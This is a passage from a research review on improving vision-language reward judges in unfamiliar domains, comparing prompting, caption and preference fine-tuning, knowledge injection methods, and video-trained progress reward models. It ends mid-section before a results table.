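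Koussios and colleagues measured how far each judge's rewards were from the true ones, ignoring differences that don't affect the best behaviour. This distance fell from 0.43 to 0.28 in CartPole and from 0.30 to 0.26 for a robot hand turning a cube. They conclude that many failures come from brittle scores rather than from misunderstanding the scene. That is a fair reading of their results, but their method already used some knowledge of the tasks. They first trained the base models on the true reward until the models could partly solve each task, and a person had to decide which changes to an image should not affect the reward. The method didn't help when a base model couldn't interpret the scene at all.

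So a rise in success after fine-tuning is, on its own, weak evidence that the model gained new knowledge. For sweep-into, the most likely explanation is a mix of better perception and better elicitation.

Using GPT-4o as a teacher also limits what the experiment shows. GPT-4o's captions helped, so it could evidently interpret the scene already, and the domain was unfamiliar to PaliGemma but not to every model. The arrangement is still practical, because a hundred captions cost much less than having GPT-4o make every comparison. But if a domain were missing from every model's training data, people or measuring instruments would have to supply the captions. A teacher that only partly understood the domain might be worse than none, because its mistakes would go into the training data and nothing in the procedure would catch them.

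MetaWorld has also been public since 2019, so either model may have trained on pictures or descriptions of it. Sweep-into is a single task, and the researchers picked it because the judge was doing badly on it.

Some simple controls would distinguish between these explanations. If PaliGemma improved as much after training on the same captions shuffled among the images, the gain would come from learning the style of the text. If training on captions of the drawer task helped with the puck task, the model would have learned something about the simulator in general. A gain that came only from correct captions of the puck and the hole would be the best sign that it had learned to recognize what is happening in this particular scene.

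### Later tests on the same simulator

As of October 2026, no one seems to have directly replicated the caption experiment. Several later studies adapt judges to MetaWorld in other ways and are relevant to what such a judge learns.

Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Preference VLM*, used five tasks that involve opening or closing doors, drawers and windows. Their judge was LIV, a model that compares images with text by cosine similarity. Without adaptation, LIV failed to produce meaningful success, whether they used its scores directly or converted them into preferences. They then froze LIV and trained small added layers on 1,000 human preferences, which they collected mostly where LIV's own labels looked doubtful. They also trained the layers, without human labels, to help predict which action the arm had taken between two consecutive images. Policies trained with the adapted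 LIV did as well as those from PEBBLE, a method that learns from human preferences alone, when PEBBLE had twice as many human preferences.

They also tried filtering out the unadapted judge's suspicious labels without human input, but this barely helped. The filter keeps a label when it agrees with a reward model trained on the judge's other labels. If the judge makes the same mistake everywhere, its labels agree with one another and the filter keeps the mistaken ones.

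In the most relevant experiment, Ghosh and colleagues took a judge adapted to closing a window and used it as the starting point for opening the window. With 500 new preferences, it led to the same success rate that PEBBLE reached with 2,000. The two goals are opposites, so a judge that had only learned to score closed windows highly should have started at a disadvantage. It seems to have learned something useful for both goals about what the images show or how actions change them. This isn't conclusive, because the 500 new labels could have reversed a learned preference, but it is better evidence of improved perception than the sweep-into result.

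*VLP* (2025) gives some support for the same idea. It trained a preference model on 45 MetaWorld tasks and used it on five others. Policies trained with the model's preferences succeeded 71.0 per cent of the time on average, against 42.2 to 60.4 per cent with preferences from other vision-language methods. The five new tasks used the same simulator, so the model had already been trained on many images from it.

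The source of the labels matters as much as their number. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) attributes noisy feedback to the gap between a model's pretraining data and its new environment. It fine-tunes the same sort of added layers on a small number of preferences from an oracle, which in simulation is usually a program that reads the true reward. Nobody has such a program where progress is hard to measure, and a few hundred expert labels may cost far more than the computing.

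The 15 per cent from 2024 also shouldn't be taken as typical of vision-language rewards today. *MARVL* (2026) reports that rewards from vision-language models matched MetaWorld's hand-designed rewards on pressing a button and closing a window, and beat them on pushing an object and opening a door.

### The missing rule in the prompt

Reversed Wordle, which the paper calls Eldrow, has the opposite difficulty from sweep-into. The judge could read every word of the game, but the changed colours made its preferences very poor. When Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues added hints about the new rules to the prompt, the correlation between the judge's preferences and the values of the best play rose to the level seen in ordinary Wordle.

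Prompting clearly worked here, but the gap it had to close was very small. A few sentences cover every difference between the two games, and the judge could still use all it knew about letters, words and guessing. The researchers also measured correlation rather than the success of a policy trained on the repaired rewards.

A further complication is that the prompt for ordinary Wordle spells out the colour code. If the judge of reversed Wordle first received that same prompt, it was given the wrong rules. The hints then corrected the prompt as much as they corrected the model, and following wrong instructions is a different problem from lacking knowledge.

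The reward-code experiments put more information into the prompt on MetaWorld, where fine-tuning had also helped. When the models wrote code from readings of the robot's own position, background knowledge about the environment raised success from 5 to 76 per cent for GPT-4o, but only from 0 to 10 per cent for Llama 3 70B.

So adding knowledge to a prompt helps only if the model can use it. Llama 3 may have understood the explanation but written bad code, in which case it might have done better if asked only to compare two situations. A weak model's failure with a full prompt therefore shows only that this model couldn't do this task, not that prompting is the wrong fix.

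The paper compares these results with the 72 per cent from PaliGemma's preferences, and presents preferences as a way to get similar performance from a small open model without specialised knowledge. That is less impressive if the 72 per cent comes from the fine-tuned judge, as it probably does, because GPT-4o would then have contributed to both results, by writing code in one case and captions in the other. Given error margins of 6 and 8 points, the two approaches performed about equally well on MetaWorld. They used different models, inputs and ways of making a reward, so the similar scores are weak evidence about which approach is better in general.

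### Manuals and laws learned from play

Wordle's rules fit in a paragraph. Most domains have longer rules, and often somebody has already written them down.

Wu, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Read and Reap the Rewards*, used the original manuals of Atari games. The manuals ran to two or three pages, too long for the language models they had, so one model first searched the manual for answers to general questions, such as what the objective was, and specific ones, such as what happens when the player hits a ghost. A second model, Macaw, was given these answers and asked whether a player who wants to win should hit the ghost. The agent then received a reward of +5 for a yes, or −5 for a no, whenever it touched that object. In Skiing, the second step involved some reasoning, because the manual never states that trees are bad, only that hitting an obstacle loses time and, elsewhere, that the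 fastest skier wins.

To make the games harder, the researchers withheld the score until the end of each game. With the extra reward, the score of A2C, a standard learning algorithm, then rose from 452 to 580 in Ms. Pac-Man and from −23 to −5 in Tennis. Over three runs, the Ms. Pac-Man gain was smaller, from 387 to 455, with a spread of more than 60 on each figure, while the Tennis gain persisted.

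These results show that rewards based on a manual can help, but not that the manual supplied the knowledge. Pac-Man is among the most famous games, and Macaw may well have already known that ghosts are dangerous. The experiments compared agents with and without the extra reward, but a better comparison would also ask Macaw the same questions with no manual. Wikipedia's description of each game was less than four lines long and led to the same scores as the official manual, which suggests that the manual's contribution may have been small. The method needed only a few correct answers about what to touch.

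Recognising the objects was harder than understanding the rules. Wu and colleagues found that Atari graphics differed too much from what standard vision models had trained on. For Skiing, they trained an object detector on 50,000 screens and used CLIP to name what it found, but the system still missed flags and confused the skier with a tree. For the other games, they calculated the objects' positions from the simulator's memory instead of using vision. Information from the manual that trees are bad couldn't help the system find a tree on the screen. Captioned images would help with that, so a domain where both the images and the rules are unfamiliar may need fine-tuning for the images and a prompt for the rules.

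A language model can try to work out a game's unwritten rules from records of play. In *From Laws to Motivation*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2024) did this with Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. They collected records of human play that described the situation before and after each action and whether the action worked. A language model compared the successful attempts and wrote down what each action needed, used up and produced. To make a wooden pickaxe in Crafter, the player needs one piece of wood and has to stand next to a table. The Minecraft recipe is three planks and two sticks, so a judge that relied on it would check for the wrong materials.

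The researchers first put these laws into the prompt of a language model that played the game directly. The model scored 12.9, compared with 8.4 when the prompt instead contained information from the paper that introduced Crafter, and 2.0 when it contained only the names of the actions. Chen and colleagues noticed that the Crafter paper leaves out the recipes for crafting tools. Official documentation can omit facts that a judge needs, and a developer may only discover this by comparing the documentation with what happens in play.

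They also had a language model turn the laws into reward code. The agent earned a point the first time it took each action under the right conditions, and lost half a point the first time it tried one with none of the conditions met. It reached 12.3 per cent on the game's scoring system, compared with 0.9 per cent for an agent rewarded only for changes in health and 50.5 per cent for human experts. The 0.9 is a doubtful baseline, because the results list no training steps for that agent and four million for the others. The results also include no agent whose reward code came from the same language model without the laws, so common sense about survival games might account for much of the improvement.

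Inferred laws can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues mention that if every successful player happened to hold two pieces of wood, the model might infer that the pickaxe needs two. An agent trained with that error would still learn to make pickaxes, though a little wastefully. A law that left out a necessary condition would instead reward the agent for attempts that fail.

### Consistency checks

Another approach tries to discard the judge's unreliable answers without giving it new facts about what counts as progress. In *LLM-Based Offline Learning for Embodied Agents via Consistency-Guided Reward Ensemble*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2024) developed COREN, a system for household tasks in the VirtualHome simulator. If an agent has to water a plant, for example, the judge must decide whether going to the living room or the balcony is the better step, which depends on where that household keeps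 its plants.

COREN asks a language model to rate each action under several differently worded prompts and then combines the ratings in three ways:

- The contextual check takes the most common rating.
- The structural check also asks factual questions, such as which objects matter for the instruction, and drops the ratings from any prompt that led to a wrong answer.
- The temporal check collects the actions the model rated highest, asks whether together they would complete the task, and drops those ratings if the model answers no.

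A small network then learns how much weight to give each of the three resulting rewards:

$$\hat r=w^{C}r^{C}+w^{S}r^{S}+w^{T}r^{T},\qquad w^{C}+w^{S}+w^{T}=1$$

It learns the weights from recorded attempts labeled as successes or failures, by making each attempt's total reward match its label. The results on detailed instructions show what each part contributes.

| Checks | How COREN combined them | Judge | Tasks completed |
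| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contextual only | – | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 47.2% |
| Structural only | – | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 52.0% |
| Temporal only | – | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 45.6% |
| All three | Majority vote | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 60.8% |
| All three | Learned weights | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 66.4% |
| All three | Learned weights | Llama 3 8B | 12.0% |

The checks clearly helped Gemini, and most of the improvement came before the success labels were added. But with Llama 3 8B, the complete system reached only 12 per cent. Voting among answers works when the right answer is already the most common one, or close to it.

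The success labels can only change how much each of the model's own ratings counts. The weights can't be negative and they add up to 1, so an action's final reward always lies between the lowest and the highest of its three ratings. The network sets the weights separately for each action, so it can reverse some of the model's preferences. But if the plant is in the living room and even the balcony's lowest rating is above the living room's highest, no choice of weights can put the living room first.

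Within that limit, the labels were useful. Lee and colleagues moved important objects to new places, relabelled the recorded attempts and retrained only the weights. COREN still completed 60.0 per cent of tasks, while simple voting among answers, which couldn't use the new labels, fell from 43.2 to 35.4 per cent. They warn that COREN's dependence on the language model becomes a problem when the domain differs greatly from the model's pretraining. Consistency checks are therefore a reasonable addition to fine-tuning in an unfamiliar domain, but a poor substitute for it.

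### When each repair should win

When choosing between prompting and fine-tuning, the kind of gap matters more than any of the numbers above. If a few rules differ from a version the judge knows, the prompt is the obvious place for them, because it is faster than fine-tuning and easier to correct when the rules change again. If the judge can't interpret the images, a longer explanation probably won't help much, and captions or preferences from the domain are more likely to help. A large body of missing facts is harder to supply. A prompt can include the facts only if somebody has written them down. Fine-tuning would have to make them usable by the judge, and none of these robot experiments tested whether it does.

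Length used to settle the matter, since Wu and colleagues couldn't fit three pages into their models. Current models can read far more than that, so the main question is now cost. Suppose the rules take up $L$ tokens, processing a token costs $c$, and fine-tuning costs $F$ in total, including the labels. The judge has to process the rules again for each of $n$ judgements, so fine-tuning is cheaper when

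$$n>\frac{F}{cL}$$

Motif lost little performance when limited to about 100,000 labelled pairs. Adding a 60-token hint to the prompt for each pair would add a trivial 6 million tokens in total, but a 50,000-token handbook would add 5 billion. Developers can reduce the extra computation by storing and reusing the model's processing of the handbook, or by retrieving only the relevant passages, as Wu and colleagues did.

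The value of $F$ varies widely. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) says that fine-tuning on domain data often takes a lot of computation, and cites a version of CLIP trained on a large collection of Minecraft videos. Koussios and colleagues trained only 180,000 parameters, or 0.2 per cent of their model. At that scale, the labels are likely to cost more than the computing. When they used ordinary preference labels instead of their label-free method, they needed about 670 comparisons to match its results in the easiest case and 13,500 in the hardest.

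Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues chose between fine-tuning and prompting partly by perplexity. A more direct test is to replace the images in each pair with accurate written descriptions and check whether the model then picks the one that shows more progress. If it does, it can already judge progress, and its errors come from misreading the images. If it still chooses badly, the next step is to add the rules to the prompt, and a few hundred labelled pairs would be enough to tell whether that worked.

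## Whether fine-tuning can add knowledge that pretraining left out

Knowledge injection means training a model on facts that its pretraining left out. A prompt can now hold a long handbook, so injecting facts into a judge is worthwhile only if the judge can then use them.

Nearly all experiments on knowledge injection test whether the model can answer questions about the new facts. A judge of progress has a harder task, because it must look at two situations and notice that a fact matters without being asked about it. The results below are therefore more likely to overstate than understate what a judge would gain.

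### Training on the articles that contain the answers

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, collected Wikipedia articles about events in the United States between August and November 2023. Their models could not have learned about these events because their training data ended earlier. GPT-4 wrote 910 multiple-choice questions from the articles, and the researchers checked the questions. They trained three models of 7 billion parameters to predict the next token of the articles, which is called continued pretraining because the developers first trained the models the same way. For comparison, they left the models unchanged and used retrieval, in which a search system finds passages that resemble the question and adds them to the prompt.

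| Model | Unchanged | Trained on the articles | Trained with reworded copies as well | Unchanged, with retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 87.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 58.5% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 87.6% |

Guessing would score 25 per cent, so Llama 2 did worse than chance even after training on the articles that contained the answers. Training on reworded copies of the articles improved all three models' accuracy, which kept rising as the number of copies increased to ten.

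Retrieval easily beat fine-tuning, but the test favored it because each question came from a single passage, and finding that passage was nearly enough to answer the question. A model judging progress from a game screen has no such question to search with. A dozen rules might apply to the screen, and the manual may describe them in words that don't appear there. Retrieval's lead would probably be smaller in this setting, though Ovadia and colleagues didn't test anything like it.

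### Why one statement of a fact is not enough

Continued pretraining lowers the model's loss (the logarithm of its perplexity) on the new text. If the text reads "The composer of Abyssal Melodies is Uriah Hawthorne," training raises the probability of that name after those words. Memorising the sentence can bring the loss close to zero even if the model can't answer a differently worded question. Ovadia and colleagues saw signs of this memorisation, since their training loss fell sharply each time the model started another pass through the same articles. *SPA* (2026), which proposes a simple way of rewriting documents for training, describes the same problem with fine-tuning on sparse text.

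When a fact is reworded many times, it follows many different openings, and the versions share little besides the names and the relation between them. Learning that relation then lowers the loss on every version at once. This is a reasonable explanation of the results, although Ovadia and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis.

However, rewording facts in the training data doesn't always enable a model to recall them in reverse order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 invented facts about fictitious celebrities, with 30 rewordings of each that kept the name and description in the same order. When the description came first in training, the model gave the right name for 96.7 per cent of new questions that started from the description, but the right description for only 0.1 per cent of those that started from the name. Models trained with the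 name first failed in the other direction, giving the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Neither more data nor extra examples of other people described in both orders helped.

A model trained on a fact in one direction can fail to recall it in reverse, and the loss explains why. If $A$ comes before $B$ in the text, training raises $p(B\mid A)$, the probability of $B$ after $A$, but nothing in the loss directly raises $p(A\mid B)$. The failure concerns facts stored in the weights, since the same kind of model can easily reverse a fact that is in its prompt.

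The order in which training documents state a fact could matter a lot for a judge. Suppose a manual says that the way to open the vault is to find a brass key. The sentence names the goal before the object, but the judge sees the object and has to recall what it is for. A judge trained only on the manual might recite the sentence perfectly and still treat a brass key as worthless. Training documents should therefore also state each fact starting from what the judge will observe.

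Changing the training method can also help. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which was trained with a different objective, scored about 80 per cent on a reversal test where Llama scored 0. Modified fine-tuning then raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and report far better results on reversal tasks. So the problem comes largely from ordinary left-to-right training, which most people fine-tuning an open model would still use.

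### Turning a small library into a large one

Ten rewordings are very few. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) started with 265 articles and short books, 1.3 million tokens in all, from the reading-comprehension test QuALITY. Training Llama 3 8B directly on these texts made it worse at answering the 4,609 questions about them.

They then built a larger corpus with a method called EntiGraph. A language model lists the people, places and concepts in a document, then takes them two or three at a time and writes about how they are related in that document. GPT-4 Turbo produced 455 million tokens this way, about 350 times as many as the source. Training Llama 3 8B on this corpus, mixed with some general text, raised its accuracy without access to the books from 39.49 to 56.22 per cent. Each doubling of the number of tokens added roughly the same amount of accuracy.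 Accuracy rose much more slowly with plain paraphrases, which the researchers stopped at 38 million tokens.

With retrieval, the original model scored 60.35 per cent and the trained model scored slightly higher, at 62.60 per cent. Training without retrieval produced most of the improvement that retrieval did.

GPT-4 answered only 51.30 per cent of these questions correctly without the books, but 86.09 per cent with them. Despite its low score without the books, it could write useful training text about them because it was given the documents. This is encouraging for unfamiliar domains, because a teacher model has to be able to read the domain's documents but needn't have learned the domain beforehand.

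It may seem odd that rewriting can help at all when it adds no information. Yang and colleagues explain this with a small mathematical model. Imagine $V$ entities, where the source states a link from any one to any other with probability $p=\lambda/V$, so that each entity has about $\lambda$ links. Training only memorises the links that the text states. At each step, the rewriter picks two entities at random. If a chain of links leads from one to the other, it writes down direct links from the starting entity to everything along the chain. After $t$ steps, the share of all possible links that the model knows is roughly

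$$\text{Acc}(t)\approx p+C\left(1-\sum_{k}\mu(k)(1-a_k)^t\right)$$

Here $C$ is the share of pairs that some chain connects, $a_k$ is the chance that one step adds a given link of type $k$, and $\mu(k)$ is the proportion of links of that type. Links that many chains pass through appear early, and rarer ones take much longer. A formula of this form fits the measured accuracy closely.

A NetHack judge needs this kind of shortcut. A manual might give the Amulet's location, at the bottom of the dungeon, on one page and the symbol for a staircase down on another. To judge progress, the model has to connect the symbol with the Amulet, and rewriting the manual can put that connection into a sentence.

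The formula also has a ceiling, which in the toy model is $C=(1-\rho)^2$, where $\rho$ is the smallest solution of $\rho=e^{\lambda(\rho-1)}$. With two links per entity, $C$ is about 0.63, but with one and a half it is only about 0.34. The toy model exaggerates by treating training as pure memorisation, but more rewriting still won't supply something that the documents omit and that doesn't follow from the rest, and any claim the rewriter adds could be wrong.

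### Documents and worked answers

Until recently, retrieval usually outperformed training. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that existing training methods levelled off below retrieval even with 700 million tokens, but that training on equal amounts of rewritten documents and question-and-answer pairs outperformed it. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on text from a 70-billion-parameter model scored 67.0 per cent on QuALITY, a relative improvement of 2.6 per cent over retrieval. Prompting the larger model to focus each document on a particular question raised the improvement to 4.4 per cent. Across two models and three sets of documents (stories, medical records and financial reports), the full method beat retrieval in five of six cases.

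Han and colleagues suspected that documents mainly supply facts, while question-answer pairs train a model to recall and reason with them. To test this, they combined documents about the QuALITY stories with question-answer pairs about unrelated medical records. The model learned more about the stories from this mix than from the story documents alone. Pairs about the stories themselves worked better still, so those pairs evidently supplied facts as well. Accuracy was poor when the answers included no explanation.

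Someone adapting a judge could try the same split. Example judgements from a familiar game, with their reasoning, might show the model how to use facts in a comparison, while documents supply the facts about the new game. If this works, it would reduce the number of expert labels needed. The split also suggests that labels such as Motif's, which record the choice without the reasoning, are a poor way to fine-tune the judge itself.

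All of this takes a lot of text, even if no person has to write it. Han and colleagues estimate, by extrapolating their curves, that a 14-billion-parameter model needs about 102 times the source text to match retrieval, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model about 813 times. The spread of topics matters too. *Scaling LLM Knowledge Boundaries via Distribution-Optimized Synthesis* (2026) reports that existing methods cover some topics repeatedly and others hardly at all, and that correcting this helped models with 0.6 to 16 billion parameters. The hundred captions that improved the robot judge are few by comparison, which is another reason to think they mostly helped PaliGemma apply what it already knew.

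### What new facts can do to old ones

Training on unknown facts can also make a model less reliable about things it knew before. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first identified which facts PaLM 2-S, a Google model, already knew. They asked each question with ten different sets of examples in the prompt, took 17 answers per set, and classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 question-answer pairs with different proportions of unknown facts.

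The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on other questions peaked when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones, and then declined as it learned the rest. A linear formula describes the pattern well:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

where $|D|$ is the size of the training set and the two $N$s count the examples that the model has learned. Every further tenth of the training set that consists of learned unknown facts costs about 0.8 percentage points.

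The worst result came from training only on unknown facts. Accuracy on questions that the original model had always answered correctly was 95.6 per cent if training stopped early, but 55.8 per cent after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that the training set didn't contain. Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns to give answers that have no basis in its existing knowledge. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. A judge with that fault might report a newly learned sign of progress in work that doesn't show it.

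Stopping training early avoids most of the harm, but it leaves most of the new facts unlearned, and the aim here is to teach them. Another remedy was to replace the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". When half the questions in the training set were unknown to the model, it then correctly answered 61.8 per cent of the questions it chose to answer, and its accuracy didn't fall with longer training. A developer could likewise train a judge to answer "neither" in unfamiliar cases, though this would add no knowledge.

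These results don't rule out adding knowledge by fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues gave the model each fact in a single short question, with no general text mixed in, and tested only one model. Yang and colleagues restated facts many times, and when they asked their model for longer summaries of the books from memory, false claims increased only slightly. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered. The test set for an adapted judge should at least include some comparisons from familiar domains, because the judge could handle the new facts well while its knowledge of the old ones deteriorates.

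### Facts that a model can recall but not build on

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, found that recalling a fact is different from being able to learn from it. They took facts that models already knew, such as which continent a place is on, and gave each answer an arbitrary label, for example "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They fine-tuned the models on the labels for some places, without mentioning continents, and tested them on others. A model that has learned that Paris goes with "crab" can work out Munich's label only by using what it knows about both cities.

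All the models learned the training examples perfectly, but they varied widely in how well they extended the pattern. They tended to do better when a simple classifier could read the original answer from the model's internal state before fine-tuning. The classifier compresses the state at the subject's name into 16 numbers $z$ and computes $\text{softmax}(Wz+b)$, which amounts to a weighted sum for each possible answer. Across 70 relations, the classifier's accuracy correlated with later success at between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of eleven models. The correlation remained at 0.70 or above after the researchers controlled for how well the model recalled the facts, how common the subjects were and how many examples there were.

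A judge that learns from preference labels faces much the same task. The labels rank some situations above others, and the judge has to extend that ranking to new situations that share a relevant property. If the labels favour tools made of metals that don't rust, the judge can generalise to a new tool only by using its knowledge of the metal. If Mehri and Schütze are right, even a judge that can name the metals that rust may fail to use that knowledge when it compares tools.

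That result is a correlation, and the facts all came from pretraining. It is not yet known whether facts added by rewritten documents become readable in the same way. Finding out would be fairly cheap, since a developer could train a judge on documents and run the classifier before paying anyone for labels.

### Learning from what happens next

Written rules don't cover everything about how a domain behaves. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) give some evidence on training with records of interaction. They studied Llama 3.1 8B acting in four text environments: an online shop (WebShop), a household (ALFWorld), a science laboratory (SciWorld) and a box-pushing puzzle (Sokoban). The model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, and reinforcement learning alone didn't change that. So they fine-tuned a second version on expert demonstrations from SciWorld, mixed with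 the model's own attempts in WebShop and ALFWorld, which raised its success rate in SciWorld to 18 per cent.

They then trained both versions with reinforcement learning in one environment and tested them in others. The last two columns show the relative change in success.

| Reinforcement learning in | Tested in | In the preparatory data? | Without preparation | With preparation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
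| Sokoban | WebShop | Yes | −56.4% | −11.2% |
| Sokoban | ALFWorld | Yes | −20.5% | −8.7% |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | Yes | −58.1% | −22.4% |
| WebShop | Sokoban | No | +2.4% | −36.2% |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | No | +12.0% | −30.5% |

Preparation preserved knowledge of the covered environments through later training, but performance worsened on Sokoban, which it left out. The Sokoban changes are smaller than they look, since the success rates were all between 9 and 14 per cent, but they were in the same direction in both comparisons.

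Because Liu and colleagues didn't filter the WebShop and ALFWorld attempts for success, much of that data showed only what the model did and what happened next. They conclude that exposure to an environment's dynamics is enough to consolidate knowledge of it. That may be right, although practice with each environment's format could explain part of the effect. The model was also acting in these environments rather than judging progress in them.

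### What each kind of data can supply

A model might have to judge progress in a chemical plant that its pretraining data barely covered. The operating manual might state that a reaction stalls above a certain temperature. Sensor logs would show how fast the temperature climbs after a valve closes. An experienced operator could compare two sets of readings and say which is closer to a finished batch.

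The judge probably needs documents, records of the dynamics and the operator's labels. It can learn facts from documents, including rare dangers that a month of logs may not contain, but manuals leave out what their authors take for granted, as the Crafter paper left out the crafting recipes. Records of the dynamics can teach it which actions and events lead to which outcomes, but not which outcomes people want. The operator's labels convey the goal and the trade-offs between, say, speed and purity. But a label shows only which option the operator chose, so the judge has to guess the reason from properties it can already recognise.

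Adding more of one kind of data therefore does little to make up for a shortage of another. Ten thousand labels would be an inefficient way to teach a rule that fits in one sentence. A judge could also learn the whole manual and still not know that the plant's owners care more about purity than speed. A sensible order would be rewritten documents, then logs, then a modest number of labelled comparisons with explanations, but nobody seems to have compared different orders or mixtures for a judge of progress.

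### An experiment on judging itself

Testing this requires a model that lacks the knowledge. *AutoDataBench* (2026) uses Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model whose pretraining text was all published before 1931. Language models compete to write training examples for Talkie from later texts, while the training method stays fixed. The test covers 1,000 later facts, a hundred for each decade from the 1930s to the 2020s, and also measures how much earlier knowledge Talkie retains. Talkie can't have learned the later facts before training on these examples, unless some leaked into its instruction training.

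An experiment could test whether Talkie can learn to judge progress in a modern game. Word overlap with the goal should be a poor measure of progress in the chosen game, which rules out the early part of NetHack, and a simulator should determine which situation in each pair shows more progress. Separate copies of Talkie would be fine-tuned on rewritten manuals, records of play, labelled comparisons and mixtures of these, with the same number of tokens for each. The control would be a copy that is not fine-tuned but has the manual in its prompt.

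Every copy should answer factual questions about the game, asked in both directions, and then judge pairs of situations that depend on those facts. Some pairs should depend on one rule and others on two rules from different pages. Reversing the goal in the prompt would show whether a judge had only learned the preferences in its labels. A copy may answer the factual questions correctly but choose the wrong situation, and do better when the same facts are in its prompt. In that case, training has stored the facts in a form the copy can't use for judging, and a longer manual is unlikely to help.

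## Reward models fine-tuned on video and tested on unseen robots, tasks and games

Most researchers who fine-tune a judge of progress train it directly on progress, using video of a robot or a player doing a task, rather than on manuals or factual questions. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey this work in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* and explain why judging progress is harder than detecting success. The same image can belong to different stages of a task, and the amount of progress it shows can depend on the goal and on what happened earlier.

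Researchers usually test these judges on something kept out of the training data, such as a task, a camera position or a game. The results are mostly good, but how much we can learn from them about an unfamiliar domain depends on where the labels came from and what was new in the test.

### Using the clock as a label

Timestamps can serve as progress labels for a recording of an expert doing a task, because the expert is usually closer to the goal later on. In a successful recording of length $T$, the frame at time $t$ gets the label $t/T$. Only the expert has to understand the domain, so this method is attractive where no existing model could supply the labels.

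Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, used elapsed time to label progress in video from 24 sources. Twenty were collections of real-robot recordings, two showed people handling objects, and two came from simulators. They took 11 evenly spaced frames from each recording and labelled them 0.0, 0.1 and so on up to 1.0. They then fine-tuned three copies of Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available vision-language model. One copy estimates progress, one picks which of two frames is closer to the goal, and one judges whether the task is complete.

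Clock labels are accurate only if the expert advances steadily. Suppose a robot spends ten seconds grasping a bottle, ten seconds waiting, and ten seconds putting the bottle in a basket. The label rises from 0.33 to 0.67 during the wait, though nothing has changed. Mistakes distort the labels more. If the robot drops the bottle and picks it up again, the frames with the bottle on the floor get higher labels than the earlier frames with the bottle in its grip.

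*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReSTEP, a dataset built to study such cases. It contains 3,156 recordings, about 15.7 hours in total, of a robot handling parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles. Annotations mark the stages of each task and the frames where something went wrong, such as an empty grasp. Every recording ends in success, including those with mistakes, so a test that only checked whether later frames score higher would favour a judge that ignored the mistakes.

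The ReSTEP labels rise in a straight line through each stage and fall during an error. If the label was rising by $\alpha$ per frame and had reached $v$ when an error of $L$ frames began, it falls in each frame of the error by

$$\beta=\min\left(\alpha,\frac{v}{L}\right)$$

With $v=0.40$, $\alpha=0.01$ and an error lasting 20 frames, the label drops to 0.20. If the stage should end at 0.50 and 50 frames remain, the label then climbs by 0.006 per frame. The size of the drop is a convention, since nobody measured how much of the task the error undid. But the label does fall during the error, when a clock label would keep rising.

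Someone has to recognise the errors, though, so this fix requires the domain knowledge that relying on the clock had avoided. Errors are also scarce. The parcel recordings contain 18 marked errors and the bottle recordings 400, many of them from sessions where a person stepped in to correct the robot.

Even with correct labels, a single image may not show how far a task has progressed. A bottle may be lying in its bin because the robot hasn't touched it yet or because the robot has just dropped it there. Wang and colleagues gave their judge a memory of earlier frames and had it output a probability for each level of progress. If an image could equally come from 20 or 80 per cent of the way through, averaging the two gives 50 per cent, which is wrong in both cases. Their judge instead outputs the likely value nearest to its previous estimate. They report that it estimated progress more accurately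 than SARM, an earlier system that also uses stage labels.

### Making failures out of successes

Expert video also contains few failures, while a policy in training fails most of the time. A judge trained only on successes has not learned to give low scores, so researchers create examples of failure from the successful recordings.

One way to simulate mistakes is to play part of a clip backwards and label it with falling progress, as is done for SARM and for ReWiND, a reward model meant to transfer to new tasks. Wang and colleagues object that a reversed clip can show something physically impossible and may not resemble a real mistake. For instance, a reversed clip of a robot pouring water shows the water rising into the jug. A model could learn to spot this impossible motion and still miss a spill.

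*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) creates examples of partial progress and failure by pairing videos of successful robot demonstrations with new instructions. The videos come from Open X-Embodiment, a large pool of robot recordings. For a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, a vision-language model might write a new instruction to put the pepper on a shelf. The video then shows partial progress, because the robot moved the pepper. If the new instruction is to clean the pot, the video shows no progress. The researchers also cut successful videos short while keeping the original instructions, and added RoboArena recordings of robots that had failed on their own, whose progress human evaluators had scored. The training set contains 45,072 episodes, each with a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion).

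They then retrained a 4-billion-parameter judge without some of this data. The figures below are the average distance between the judge's score and the correct one, so lower is better.

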